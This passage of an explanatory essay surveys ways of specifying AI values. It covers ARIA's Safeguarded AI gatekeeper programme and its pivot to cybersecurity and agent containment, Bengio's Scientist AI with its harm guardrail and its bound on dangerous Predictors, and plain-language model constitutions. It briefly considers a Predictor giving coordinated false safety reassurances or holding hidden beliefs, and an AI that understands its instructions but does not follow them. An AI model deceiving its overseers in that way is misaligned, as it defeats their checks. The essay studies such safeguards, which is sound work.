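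The paper ranks ways of writing the specification from level 0, which has none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. At level 4, the top layer of the specification is written in logic, but neural networks supply some of the human concepts it uses. For example, the formula might require that the object in the vault satisfy is_diamond(x), and a trained network would decide which objects do. If that network accepts a good glass copy, the proof can be valid even though the diamond is gone. Values formalized this way therefore depend on the network learning a concept that matches the human one, although the AI that makes the plans can use any concepts.

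One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. They accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

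*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way to narrow this gap. An agent would keep improving its predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version that a program can verify. Some existing methods can measure the error that such a simplification introduces.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The main attempt to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

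That plan changed because AI advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme was about to choose a team to develop the machine-learning abilities it needed, but ARIA cancelled the competition because he by then expected many of those abilities to appear soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

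The programme now aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and other work with proofs attached. It is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

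Cybersecurity suits formal methods because engineers can define many of the important properties exactly. For example, whether a program reads memory that doesn't belong to it has a definite answer that doesn't depend on a theory of harm. The change makes success more likely, but even complete success would do little to answer the harder question of how to specify harm. A verified lock could protect the diamond from hackers without anyone formalising what its owner wants.

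People remain essential in the new plan. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples before they approve a specification. Another part studies how the people affected by a system could decide together which risks are acceptable.

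### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, another combined scheme, keeps much more of the reasoning in ordinary language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

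*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose core is a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Before training, another program rewrites most of the data as records of who said what. For example, "The diamond is in the vault" becomes "The guard said that the diamond is in the vault", which is true even if the guard lied. The original sentence becomes a hypothesis whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. Asking about the hypothesis should then produce what the direct translator in ARC's thought experiment would say, while asking about the record only produces what a person would say.

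The Predictor can answer straight from its neural network, or it can use an Explainer, which proposes other statements that bear on the question. If z stands for the possible truth values of those statements, the probability of y in context x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

Suppose the Explainer proposes "someone swapped the diamond for a copy", and the Predictor assigns this a 20% probability. It gives the diamond a 5% chance of being in the vault after a swap and a 98% chance otherwise. Together, these imply that the diamond has about a 79% chance of being in the vault (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.98). If the network's direct answer was 95%, at least one of its probabilities is wrong, and training would penalise the inconsistency. Current language models receive no such training, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that their probabilities break even simpler rules, such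 as that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

Values come in mainly through the guardrail. Let p be the predicted probability of a particular harm if the system acts, and p₀ the probability if it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the action when

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α.

If a plan for the diamond raises the risk of injury from 1% to 5%, the left side is about 1.65, so a threshold α of 1 would block it. The threshold is exact, but the harm is described in ordinary language, so the guardrail is only as good as the Predictor's interpretation of words like "injury". The system can learn that someone made a contested moral claim, such as "torture is wrong", but Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it will discover whether the claim is true.

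They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores on the training objective, and C is how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the limit would be 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both are small. To sustain a harmful plan, a Predictor would have to give many false reassurances that fit together, and training never rewards it for what its answers cause. The limit doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest Predictor.

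Scientist AI restricts the statements in its explanations but not the network's internal computation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words, so they don't regard the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as fully solved. They argue that such beliefs would have to distort many safety answers in a coordinated way to be dangerous. But a single false answer about a diamond might be enough to lose it, and their argument applies only to harms that require many false answers or very large errors.

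Some of the design is unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also leave open the empirical question of whether training mostly on records of what people said will teach the Predictor to judge what is true. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components at scale.

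### Values in plain language

The companies that build the leading models mostly use neither approach. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Both documents describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave, and the companies train their models to follow them. The constitution relies mainly on the model's judgement, adds a short list of absolute prohibitions, and generally uses words like "good" in their everyday sense. The Model Spec ranks instructions, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's, which override a user's. For example, if a security firm (the developer) tells the AI never to open the vault at night, the AI should normally refuse an owner (the user) who asks for the diamond at 2 a.m.

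This is close to level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where a black-box AI interprets a specification written in natural language. Plain language avoids many problems of formal values. An owner can mention the grandmother, explain why a glass copy won't do, and leave the AI to work out that a rebuilt diamond probably won't either. But nobody can prove that the AI will comply, and it will understand the instructions as intended only if its concepts match those of the people who wrote them.

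In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that AI systems and people share the same concepts. They use an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and any observation that fits one meaning fits the other. A more practical example is an image classifier that learned to call a picture "wolf" when there was snow in the background. People usually sort out such misunderstandings by talking and acting together, and the researchers think AI systems need to do the same.

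Dalrymple has become much more optimistic about the match. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress in alignment. In a passage quoted in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, he says that the most efficient way to gain strategic abilities turns out to involve "learning basically all human concepts", which makes alignment much easier than he had thought.

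If Dalrymple is right, plain language may be enough for many purposes. But he also thinks that strategic abilities can exist without moral ones, so an AI that understood its instructions perfectly might still not follow them.
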